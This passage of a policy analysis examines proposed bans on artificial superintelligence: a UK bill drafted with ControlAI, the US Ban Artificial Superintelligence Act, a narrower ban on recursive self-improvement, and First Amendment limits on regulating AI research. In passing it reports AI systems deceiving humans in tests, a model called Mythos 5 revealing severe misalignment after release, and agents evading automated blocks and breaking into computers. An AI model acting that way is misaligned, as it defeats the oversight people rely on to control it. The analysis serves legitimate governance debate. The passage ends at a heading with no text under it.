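Both sides can use the finding, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: the model is capable of causing one, it would try, and the safeguards fail. Call the probabilities *c*, *m* and *s*, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The risk is then

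*c* × *m* × *s*.

With invented values of 1%, 10% and 20%, the risk is 0.02%. If a later model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. To keep it at 0.02%, developers would have to reduce *m* × *s* by a factor of a hundred before the model was ready.

Opponents of a ban can emphasise the current value of *c*. Independent researchers who worry about takeover looked at Anthropic's argument and did not conclude that its models were close to causing a catastrophe. An immediate halt to all advanced development would do its full harm now, to prevent a danger that current models probably do not pose. In the meantime, researchers could learn from survivable failures like the one at Hugging Face, which the case for resilience depends on.

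Supporters can reply that *c* is the one factor that every AI company is spending billions of dollars to increase. If people are safe because the models are weak, that protection will disappear as the models improve. It may disappear quickly, since METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress has sped up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

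Supporters of a ban have the stronger argument about where the risk is heading, while opponents have the stronger argument about how high it is now. Taken alone, the review supports a limit that takes effect when models reach a stated capability, unless safeguards have improved enough by then. Such a limit would resemble the proposals to tie a pause to test results, and it would not restrict most current research.

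Such a limit needs a reliable test, though, and none exists. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's checks before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. A legislature that wanted to wait for clear evidence would therefore have to fund much better measurement first and decide in advance what to do if the results remained unclear.

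## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a backbench MP from the governing Labour Party, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026, and MPs may debate a different text. A backbencher can introduce a bill with only a title and a short summary, according to the website Parallel Parliament. The introduced bill states its purpose in nearly the same words as the draft, but Parliament lists it under a shorter title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons,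 quotes a definition that differs from the May draft by one word, so ControlAI may have revised the text since then.

### A definition based on what a system could defeat

ControlAI defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Most other definitions compare a system with human minds.

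This definition fits the fear of takeover better than one that compares intellects. A system that outclassed every living mathematician but posed no threat to the state would not count, while one that obeyed its owner perfectly would count if the owner could use it to overthrow the government. Sobel's earlier proposal for an AI "kill switch" was narrower in this respect. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

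The new definition is vague at the lower end. "Circumvent" is a much weaker word than "neutralise", and the draft does not specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. A prosecutor might argue that a very good hacking agent qualifies because it can damage national security without the intelligence services catching it. A system's legality would also depend on how strong the authorities are, so a system that legally counted as a superintelligence might no longer count if the police and armed forces acquired better defences.

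The bill's definition, like the one in the draft treaty, is impossible to test safely. But ControlAI's draft restricts three kinds of "precursor" instead of limiting computation.

| Precursor | Meaning | What the Home Secretary must include | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building a superintelligence | Computing capacity designed for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, if known, why |
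| Skill | An ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence | Breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology | Developers take official precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | A scientific or technological goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally work on it |

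The skills count only if a system can use them "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction. To protect free speech, the draft does not count persuading people to express an opinion as manipulation. This is sensible, but it leaves out one route to a slow takeover, in which AI systems talk voters and officials into handing over power.

### Recklessness and ordinary AI development

Clause 7 creates two main offences. One is intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The other requires only reckless disregard of the risk. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have.

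The bill's effect on ordinary companies depends mainly on how courts would establish that risk. Under clause 8, they would presume a substantial risk whenever someone's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. New general-purpose models routinely show such improvements. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year.

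A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had behaved unreasonably. A company could defend itself by following the official precautions, but those are meant to prevent material improvements in these same skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills in training, and watch for other abilities that might transfer to them. Programming is one such ability, because a model that is good at programming can also find weaknesses in software. The bill could therefore stop companies from training better general-purpose models in Britain, even though it appears to forbid only superintelligence.

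Developers take an even greater risk when they work on these skills intentionally, because clause 7 treats anything designed to materially improve one of them as facilitating superintelligence. A security firm that built a better agent for testing its clients' defences, with their permission, would be improving the agent's ability to break into computers, and its good purpose would not be a legal defence. Hugging Face needed a capable model to respond to an attack, which suggests that such a rule might weaken British defenders.

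### Penalties and enforcement

An individual who commits an offence under clause 7 could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. Courts would have to consider the offender's seniority, precautions and cooperation. Junior staff could still be guilty, because clause 22 treats anyone who takes part in the offending work as having committed the offence. They would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

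The Home Secretary could send inspectors into business premises without a warrant, though not into private homes. Inspectors could demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the developer watch or keep the questions. This is one of the better ideas in the draft, because a developer that never sees a test cannot train its models to pass it, so the results should be more informative than the scores companies publish for their own models.

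The Home Secretary could also halt work in two ways. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. It lasts as long as the Home Secretary specifies, and the draft sets no maximum. An emergency direction can apply to a developer that has done nothing wrong, if one of its systems is close to a dangerous level in a precursor skill. It lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after explaining why to Parliament. The Home Secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would work for an emergency direction, but not for a suspension notice. The draft creates no right of appeal against either, so a developer would presumably have to seek judicial review.

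Emergency directions resemble the limits tied to capability that METR's findings support, and they would depend on the same missing measurements.

### A university team's research agent

Clause 14 makes it a crime to work intentionally on an accelerant, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. Automated AI research is the only accelerant the draft requires the Home Secretary to list.

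Suppose the Home Secretary has made the regulations that bring the ban into effect, and a university team wants language models small enough to run on cheap phones in rural clinics. The team builds an agent that proposes changes to the training method, writes the code, runs experiments on a few rented chips and uses the results to choose what to try next.

The work clearly counts as AI research under clause 6, which mentions choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and training models. The clause sets no minimum size, so work that uses only a few chips still counts. The outcome depends on whether the agent has "material autonomy". An agent has it if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

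If a researcher approves every round of experiments before an AI agent runs it, the agent lacks material autonomy, so clause 14 does not apply, and neither does the part of clause 7 that treats automated research as facilitating superintelligence. The team should not face the penalties in clause 17 unless its models improve in one of the precursor skills and the team intended this or was reckless about it. However, clause 6 defines automated research as an *objective*, so if the team plans to let a later version of the agent work alone, it might already be breaking the law even though a person approves every step.

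Clause 5, on skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such rule for approvals, so a student who approved forty experiments without reading them might satisfy it. The draft also doesn't define a "material stage", so the team could not be sure whether to approve each experiment, each day's work or each change of direction.

Now suppose the team approves the overall goal on Friday and lets the agent choose and run experiments until Monday. The agent has material autonomy, so the team has intentionally worked on automated AI research, an offence under clause 14. It has probably also committed the more general offence in clause 7, because that clause classifies such work as designed to facilitate superintelligence, whatever the team intended.

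Under clause 7, a university also could not defend itself by arguing that the researchers intended to help patients, that they followed a voluntary code of practice, or that the automated research was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Under clause 17, each researcher could in theory go to prison for life. A university with a turnover of £500 million could be fined up to £50 million, and each day of the weekend would count as a separate offence. It is less clear whether the court would have to destroy the team's models and records, because the destruction clause covers items used in or produced by work on a superintelligence, and a small model for phones is not a superintelligence.

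No sensible judge would impose a life sentence for this, and prosecutors might well ignore it. But researchers would have to rely on that restraint, and the university's lawyers would probably stop the project long before a case reached court. Similar problems might arise with older, simpler tools, such as the programs researchers have used for years to search automatically through possible neural network designs. Whether such a program has "material autonomy" might depend on whether a court thought setting the limits of the search amounted to specifying the design.

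The ban would also cover safety research. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. Under the ban, this experiment would probably have been illegal in Britain unless a person approved each stage. People who expect AI systems to help solve alignment would consider this a serious mistake.

### Which restrictions need a justification

There are good reasons not to exempt research based on its purpose. Almost any AI company could describe its automated research as work on safety or medicine, and a better training method developed for clinical models may also improve a frontier model. Recursive self-improvement is also the development most likely to make humans lose control faster than they can react. If a legislature wanted to forbid one line of AI research, it would be the most reasonable choice.

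However, these are not good reasons to treat a few rented chips like a data centre. The draft has no licence the university could apply for, no exemption for small experiments and no condition for ending the ban, although a later Parliament could repeal it.

The draft contains a sound test of necessity but applies it to the wrong part of the law. Before requiring precautions on skills, the Home Secretary must publish an assessment of the threats the precautions address and how they would reduce those threats. The assessment must include evidence that the precautions "do not restrict activities beyond what is required" by the threats. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. No independent body checks the assessment, but ministers would at least have to give their reasons.

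None of this applies to the ban on automated research. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers must justify a precaution enforced by a fine, but they need not justify forbidding research under threat of life imprisonment. Extending the duty to clause 14 would be a simple improvement, because ministers would then have to explain what danger a small, isolated experiment poses and why a lighter rule, such as registration, would not be enough.

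Ministers could also add lines of research to the list of accelerants. The drafters apparently meant both Houses of Parliament to approve each addition, but the relevant subsection refers to itself instead of to the power it is supposed to control. Read literally, it might let an addition take effect unless either House objected. This is almost certainly a mistake, like several other wrong cross-references in the draft, and lawyers could easily correct it. Leaving it uncorrected would matter a good deal, because each addition would create a new crime.

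### Why its sponsors want a national ban

Introducing the bill, Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control. According to Pinsent Masons, he said that one built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of infrastructure and run influence operations. He presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. In a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he had made a similar case and complained that the government still had not introduced a promised bill on the most advanced AI.

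Sovereignty is a weak reason for Britain to act alone. A superintelligence built in California or Hangzhou could reach British computers over the internet, and Britain would have given up any influence over how its makers designed it. In the earlier formula, *p* and *q* would be almost equal. A British ban would have some direct effect, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the offences cover work abroad if a substantial part of organising the work takes place in Britain. But the company could move the work and its managers abroad, since the ban does not cover research done entirely elsewhere.

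The better argument for the ban is diplomatic. ControlAI describes it as a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Sobel has argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety must be part of its presidency, because delaying international talks increases the danger of losing control. A ban at home might make British diplomats more credible when they ask other countries to accept one. It might also leave them with less to offer in exchange, and neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in following Britain's example.

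Sobel says that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. On 11 September a smaller group of more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill itself. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Former ministers and officials know how governments work, so their support suggests that they think a law of this kind is practical, but it does not answer the criticisms of particular clauses.

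### The government's alternative

The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Narayan had set out its current policy on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill. He acknowledged that AI could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if its capabilities advanced faster than people's ability to control it. But he thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's break-ins.

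Most of his programme consists of resilience measures. The government has committed £115 million to two projects, one on defending against AI-assisted biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. It is spending another £210 million on the cyber security of public services and £90 million on the wider economy. A separate bill would require health, energy and transport services to manage cyber threats better. The AI Security Institute continues to test models and work with their developers, and is tightening its own test environments after the incident with Mythos 5.

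These measures are useful, and none would threaten a university team with prison. But they mostly protect possible victims and do little to bind the companies whose agents might escape. Narayan told Parliament that the organisations affected by the break-ins had all met the cyber security standards that applied to them. If so, better standards for victims are not enough on their own. The government publishes advice on keeping AI agents within their limits and may strengthen it or a planned code of practice, but Narayan did not announce a legal duty to isolate and monitor dangerous tests.

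It is also uncertain how long the government will keep this position. In July, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to the AI Security Institute and a planned bill to make regulation favour economic growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October, the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address and how far they should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

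### Its progress in Parliament

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes.

The second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed the bill twelfth for that day. Time usually runs out after the first few bills, so MPs almost certainly did not debate it. It is also not among the 28 backbench bills that UK Parliament listed for 4 December. It still seems to be waiting for a second reading, with little chance of getting one while the government opposes it.

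The campaign has continued outside the bill. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, would use a debate that evening to ask for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement to control it.

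## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Sobel introduced his bill in London, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a broader one in Washington, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban AI systems that show certain warning signs of it, and pause the most advanced AI development until a new government department had written safety rules.

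### The data centre bill that came first

Sanders had tried a less direct approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would have barred anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. Sanders' office called this a "reasonable pause" in AI development in its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but companies could have kept training new models in their existing data centres.

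Only one of the conditions has much to do with takeover. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would have to keep data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate, let communities reject them, end subsidies for them and guarantee union jobs. These may be good policies, but a halt that depended on all of them could continue long after researchers had solved alignment.

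The bill would also ban exporting chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover almost the whole world, including America's allies.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The September bill deals with AI systems themselves. Its sponsors first described it in a one-page summary on 3 September, and the wording changed before they introduced it. The table compares that summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), with the introduced text as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that met either definition would be illegal.

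| | Summary, 3 September | Introduced bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by intellect | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Definition by power | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

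The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" makes a large difference for models about as capable as people. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work. If he was right, the summary's definition would have banned Astra. The introduced bill gives such a model more room, because it would have to outperform humans to be banned.

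How much more room there is depends on which humans AI is compared with. A leading model probably already beats an average adult at most written tasks, but it does not beat the best specialist in every field. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "most" domains. A list that split mathematics into twenty subjects and treated all physical skills as one would lead to a different answer than a list that did the reverse.

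Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, raised a similar concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the summary naive about how hard it is to measure AI systems and warned that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". For example, an administration that disliked a company might choose the tests that the company's models were most likely to pass.

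The definition by power is similar to the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and to ControlAI's definition for Britain, and safely testing whether a system meets it is just as hard.

### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty. Training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of the pause's threshold. The high threshold makes the pause fairly easy to enforce, since the 16-chip cluster permitted by the draft treaty would need about twenty years to reach it. The pause would also not affect most university research.

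Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Unlike the 2023 letter, the bill sets a condition for resuming training, but that condition depends on the government's progress rather than the safety of AI. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, or Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the staff.

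The department would have an advisory board of AI experts. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Any company that built or sold such systems would also need a federal charter. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

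People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. ControlAI's bill would allow life sentences but only fine companies, so the American bill might deter companies more.

The department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. The pause would begin regardless of these efforts, even if China agreed to nothing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't answer the worry that a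 Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Would the bill ban today's models?

The most far-reaching part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. Deployment would include use inside the company that built the system.

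The bill lists six such traits. Schlangen and Roll Call between them identify five. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors gave as an example of a banned ability when they announced the bill.

| Trait | Do current systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, as the 2026 break-ins showed |
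| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, if a little help is enough |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, in tests and sometimes in ordinary use |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes, if rewriting its own tools or instructions counts |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Unclear; OpenAI's agents evaded automated blocks, but investigators found no fight against shutdown |

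The sponsors supplied the evidence for the first two. Schlangen quotes their September press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". If that is true and the bill means what it appears to mean, it would outlaw the leading companies' current models as soon as it took effect.

The act might also cover individuals, since it forbids possession. Someone who had downloaded a capable open model to a home computer would have a system that could help to break into other computers, and would need to delete it or risk prosecution.

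The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A court could read those words as either limiting or extending the bill's list of six traits. Under the first reading, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular system's ability might lead to superintelligence. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, but it would stay legal because nobody expects it to become a superintelligence. Under the second reading, the six traits are only examples, and other abilities that could lead to superintelligence would also count. These could include planning, memory, programming and almost any improvement in a general-purpose model. The first reading would make the law much more reasonable, but it would still ban a frontier model that speeds up AI research.

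Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible "medical breakthroughs". His comments are consistent with a ban on current frontier models, because a narrow program for reading X-rays could stay legal. But the general-purpose models that might help most with medical research also tend to be good at AI research.

A company might be able to keep a model by removing its dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision. Developers can train a model to refuse to attack computers, but this does not remove its ability to attack them. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be harder still, because a developer would have to take away much of the model's skill at programming and mathematics, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

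The precursor rule also leaves the department with little to license. After the pause, the department would issue charters to companies that built advanced AI, but nearly every system above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would probably have at least one forbidden trait. The sponsors presumably wanted a working licensing system. They could get one by treating the traits as a reason for closer inspection and banning only systems that their developers could not control.

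### Recklessness and harm not yet done

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and courts apply this standard to many serious crimes. If the penalties covered only intentional violations, a company could train an extremely dangerous model and escape punishment by saying that it had only wanted a better chatbot.

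The list of traits makes the objection more serious. Anyone who trains a larger model knows it will probably be better at hacking and AI research than the last one, so a prosecutor could argue that nearly every frontier training run disregarded that risk. A narrower list would solve most of this problem while still allowing recklessness charges against developers who ignore real signs of danger.

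His broader complaint is that the bill would punish people for what their systems could do rather than for harm the systems had caused. Supporters have a good answer, which is that if a takeover would be irreversible, a law that applied only after the harm would be useless. The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which a person can incur without hurting anyone.

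The comparison also shows why the bill needs more precise definitions. A prosecutor in a nuclear case can point to enriched uranium or bomb parts, which have few innocent uses, but a model's ability to write good software has many. Legislators can reasonably forbid a dangerous capability before it does harm, but they should describe it precisely enough for developers to know in advance which systems are legal. The reported definitions of the six traits do not do that. A ban on funding and developing research systems would also raise constitutional questions.

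### A ban that developers could end

Marcus is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But he opposed the bill the day it was announced. He called a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI "too broad" and argued that it would leave the United States behind. He also thought the sponsors paid too much attention to hypothetical dangers and too little to the harm AI does now.

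He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers freely build narrow tools, as well as systems that were well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers would have to show an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight before building anything that combined more intelligence, generality and autonomy.

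At first this would work much like a ban, since no company could provide that assurance today, but it would give companies a reason to fund safety research, because success would let them build the system. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company that solved alignment completely would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban on superintelligence. Aguirre's wording would give great power to whoever judged the evidence. It would also need reliable tests of alignment, which METR and Cotra found missing, and without them the effective ban would continue.

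### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a much shorter bill. On 6 November he wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In a *Machine Gods* podcast interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. He wanted the ban to last until people had better control of the situation, which would make it a pause with no clear end point. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a temporary ban as part of a wider AI bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

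The day before Casar's post, METR published an estimate that made the idea seem more urgent. According to Schlangen, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research accounted for most of the acceleration.

Suppose the rate of progress has doubled. If AI is responsible for more than half of the increase, it contributes between a quarter and a half of the current rate, and people, chips and money still contribute the rest. This is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, at least at one company and on tasks with clear goals. It is much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, since one speed-up need not lead to another.

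A narrow ban would be easier to justify than the full bill. It would address the development most likely to escape human control and let companies keep selling their existing models. But it may not be easier to define. When an interviewer asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

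Legislators could forbid AI systems from doing research without human approval, as ControlAI's draft does, but careless approvals and small university experiments would cause the same problems. They could instead use the American bill's phrase, "automate or greatly accelerate". That would cover the speed-up METR found but might also forbid engineers from using AI to write code. The speed-up is hard to measure, because someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Schlangen thinks people could debate whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, though he points out that the word "automate" does not depend on that judgement.

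A better rule might apply only to companies that train models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It could forbid them from letting AI agents choose and run experiments on new training methods without the department's approval. The university team could continue, and engineers could still use AI to check or write code. But a small group might discover a much better method below the threshold, and officials would have to watch for that separately.

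Enforcing this would be harder than enforcing a limit on training runs, because AI agents doing research may look much like AI agents doing other programming. The government would probably need inspectors inside the companies, with access to the agents' records. That is practical while only a few companies are at the frontier. METR could make its estimate because Anthropic cooperated, but an inspector would need a legal right to the same information.

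The ban would also shrink the United States' lead more slowly than a full pause would. If it removed all of AI's contribution, Anthropic's progress would slow by a quarter to a half. A rival six months behind that kept up today's pace would then need one to two years to catch up, compared with six months under a full pause. The lead would shrink even more slowly if the ban allowed coding assistants. These figures assume that the rival's progress stays steady, but people fear recursive self-improvement because it might accelerate progress. If a Chinese company achieved it while American companies obeyed a ban, the lead could disappear much faster. An agreement with China would therefore be almost as important for this ban as for a full pause.

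### Its chances in Congress

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's ban is permanent. These endorsements go further than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they come from far fewer people.

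Some people who worry about superintelligence did not back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China.

President Trump is a much bigger obstacle. In the week the bill appeared, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders urged him to discuss a ban with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, Trump described a contest with a very large prize and did not mention the harm that losing control would cause, and a government that sees the contest that way will race.

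Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and Fortune said it was unlikely to pass. Trump could veto it if it did. The sponsors seem to have been thinking partly about later elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives wanted both Congress and possible Democratic presidential candidates to prioritize the ban, and Sanders said that candidates had "got to start talking about it now".

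Milder proposals may have a better chance of passing. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could appeal to companies that dislike following different rules in each state. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban only the most dangerous ones.

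S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes before then. If it lapses, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it and could revise the list of precursors.

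## US courts: protection of research and a suit to halt AI development

If Congress passed a law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, AI companies and researchers would challenge it in court. They would probably rely mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how judges might apply it to limits on AI. Both want restrictions on dangerous AI to survive in court, and Scher co-wrote the draft treaty that would ban research, so their warnings about what judges might strike down deserve some weight. They think effective regulation is possible, but limits on research would be much harder to defend than limits on products.

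### Which parts of AI development are speech

The most useful precedent is Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption software. In the 1990s Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and published a paper about it. Federal rules treated such software as a weapon that needed an export licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that he was not free to teach his method, present it at conferences or discuss it online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech.

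An appeals court also sided with him in 1999, but only on source code, the text that programmers write and read. On Mark and Scher's reading, it refused the same protection to object code, the version that machines run. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the ruling isn't binding. Other courts have since tended to protect the expression in code while letting governments regulate its function.

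Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, argue about them and teach them in graduate courses. That protection may be weaker inside a company than at a university. A model's weights are probably not protected, because they only instruct a machine and engineers don't use them to explain ideas to each other.

The draft treaty restricts research because better training methods would weaken a compute limit. But research on those methods is the part of AI development with the strongest claim to constitutional protection, which makes it harder to prevent a takeover by law. The treaty's ban on teaching and publishing certain methods would be especially hard to defend. Ratifying the treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court has held since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override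 constitutional rights.

### Is a model's output speech?

A company might also argue that its model's answers are speech, and that a law forcing it to change the model is therefore censorship. The law professor Peter Salib thinks AI outputs are not protected speech. He argues that an AI system has no constitutional rights and that neither its developer nor its user decides what it will write, so nobody with rights is speaking. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, emphasises the audience's rights and does not think protection depends on who or what produced the text, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda and people may read the words of the dead.

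Mark and Scher take an intermediate position. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with an AI system, much as they protect work made with other tools, but not to give the system its own rights. Corporations have speech rights because they are associations of people, and a language model is not one. A sound also isn't speech just because someone hears it, as when a tree falls.

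The dispute matters less for a sudden takeover than for other dangers. An AI agent breaks into a computer by producing text, but so does a human hacker, and judges do not excuse hacking because it involves writing text. The dispute matters more for a slow takeover by persuasion, because persuasion is the speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly.

It could also affect compulsory safety tests. Mark and Scher note that safety training can worsen a model's political bias, so a company might complain that a test forces it to change the model's opinions. They would answer that tests for scheming or power-seeking restrict the model's conduct rather than its opinions. This seems right in principle, though regulators often have only a model's words to judge its conduct by.

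### Stopping publication in advance

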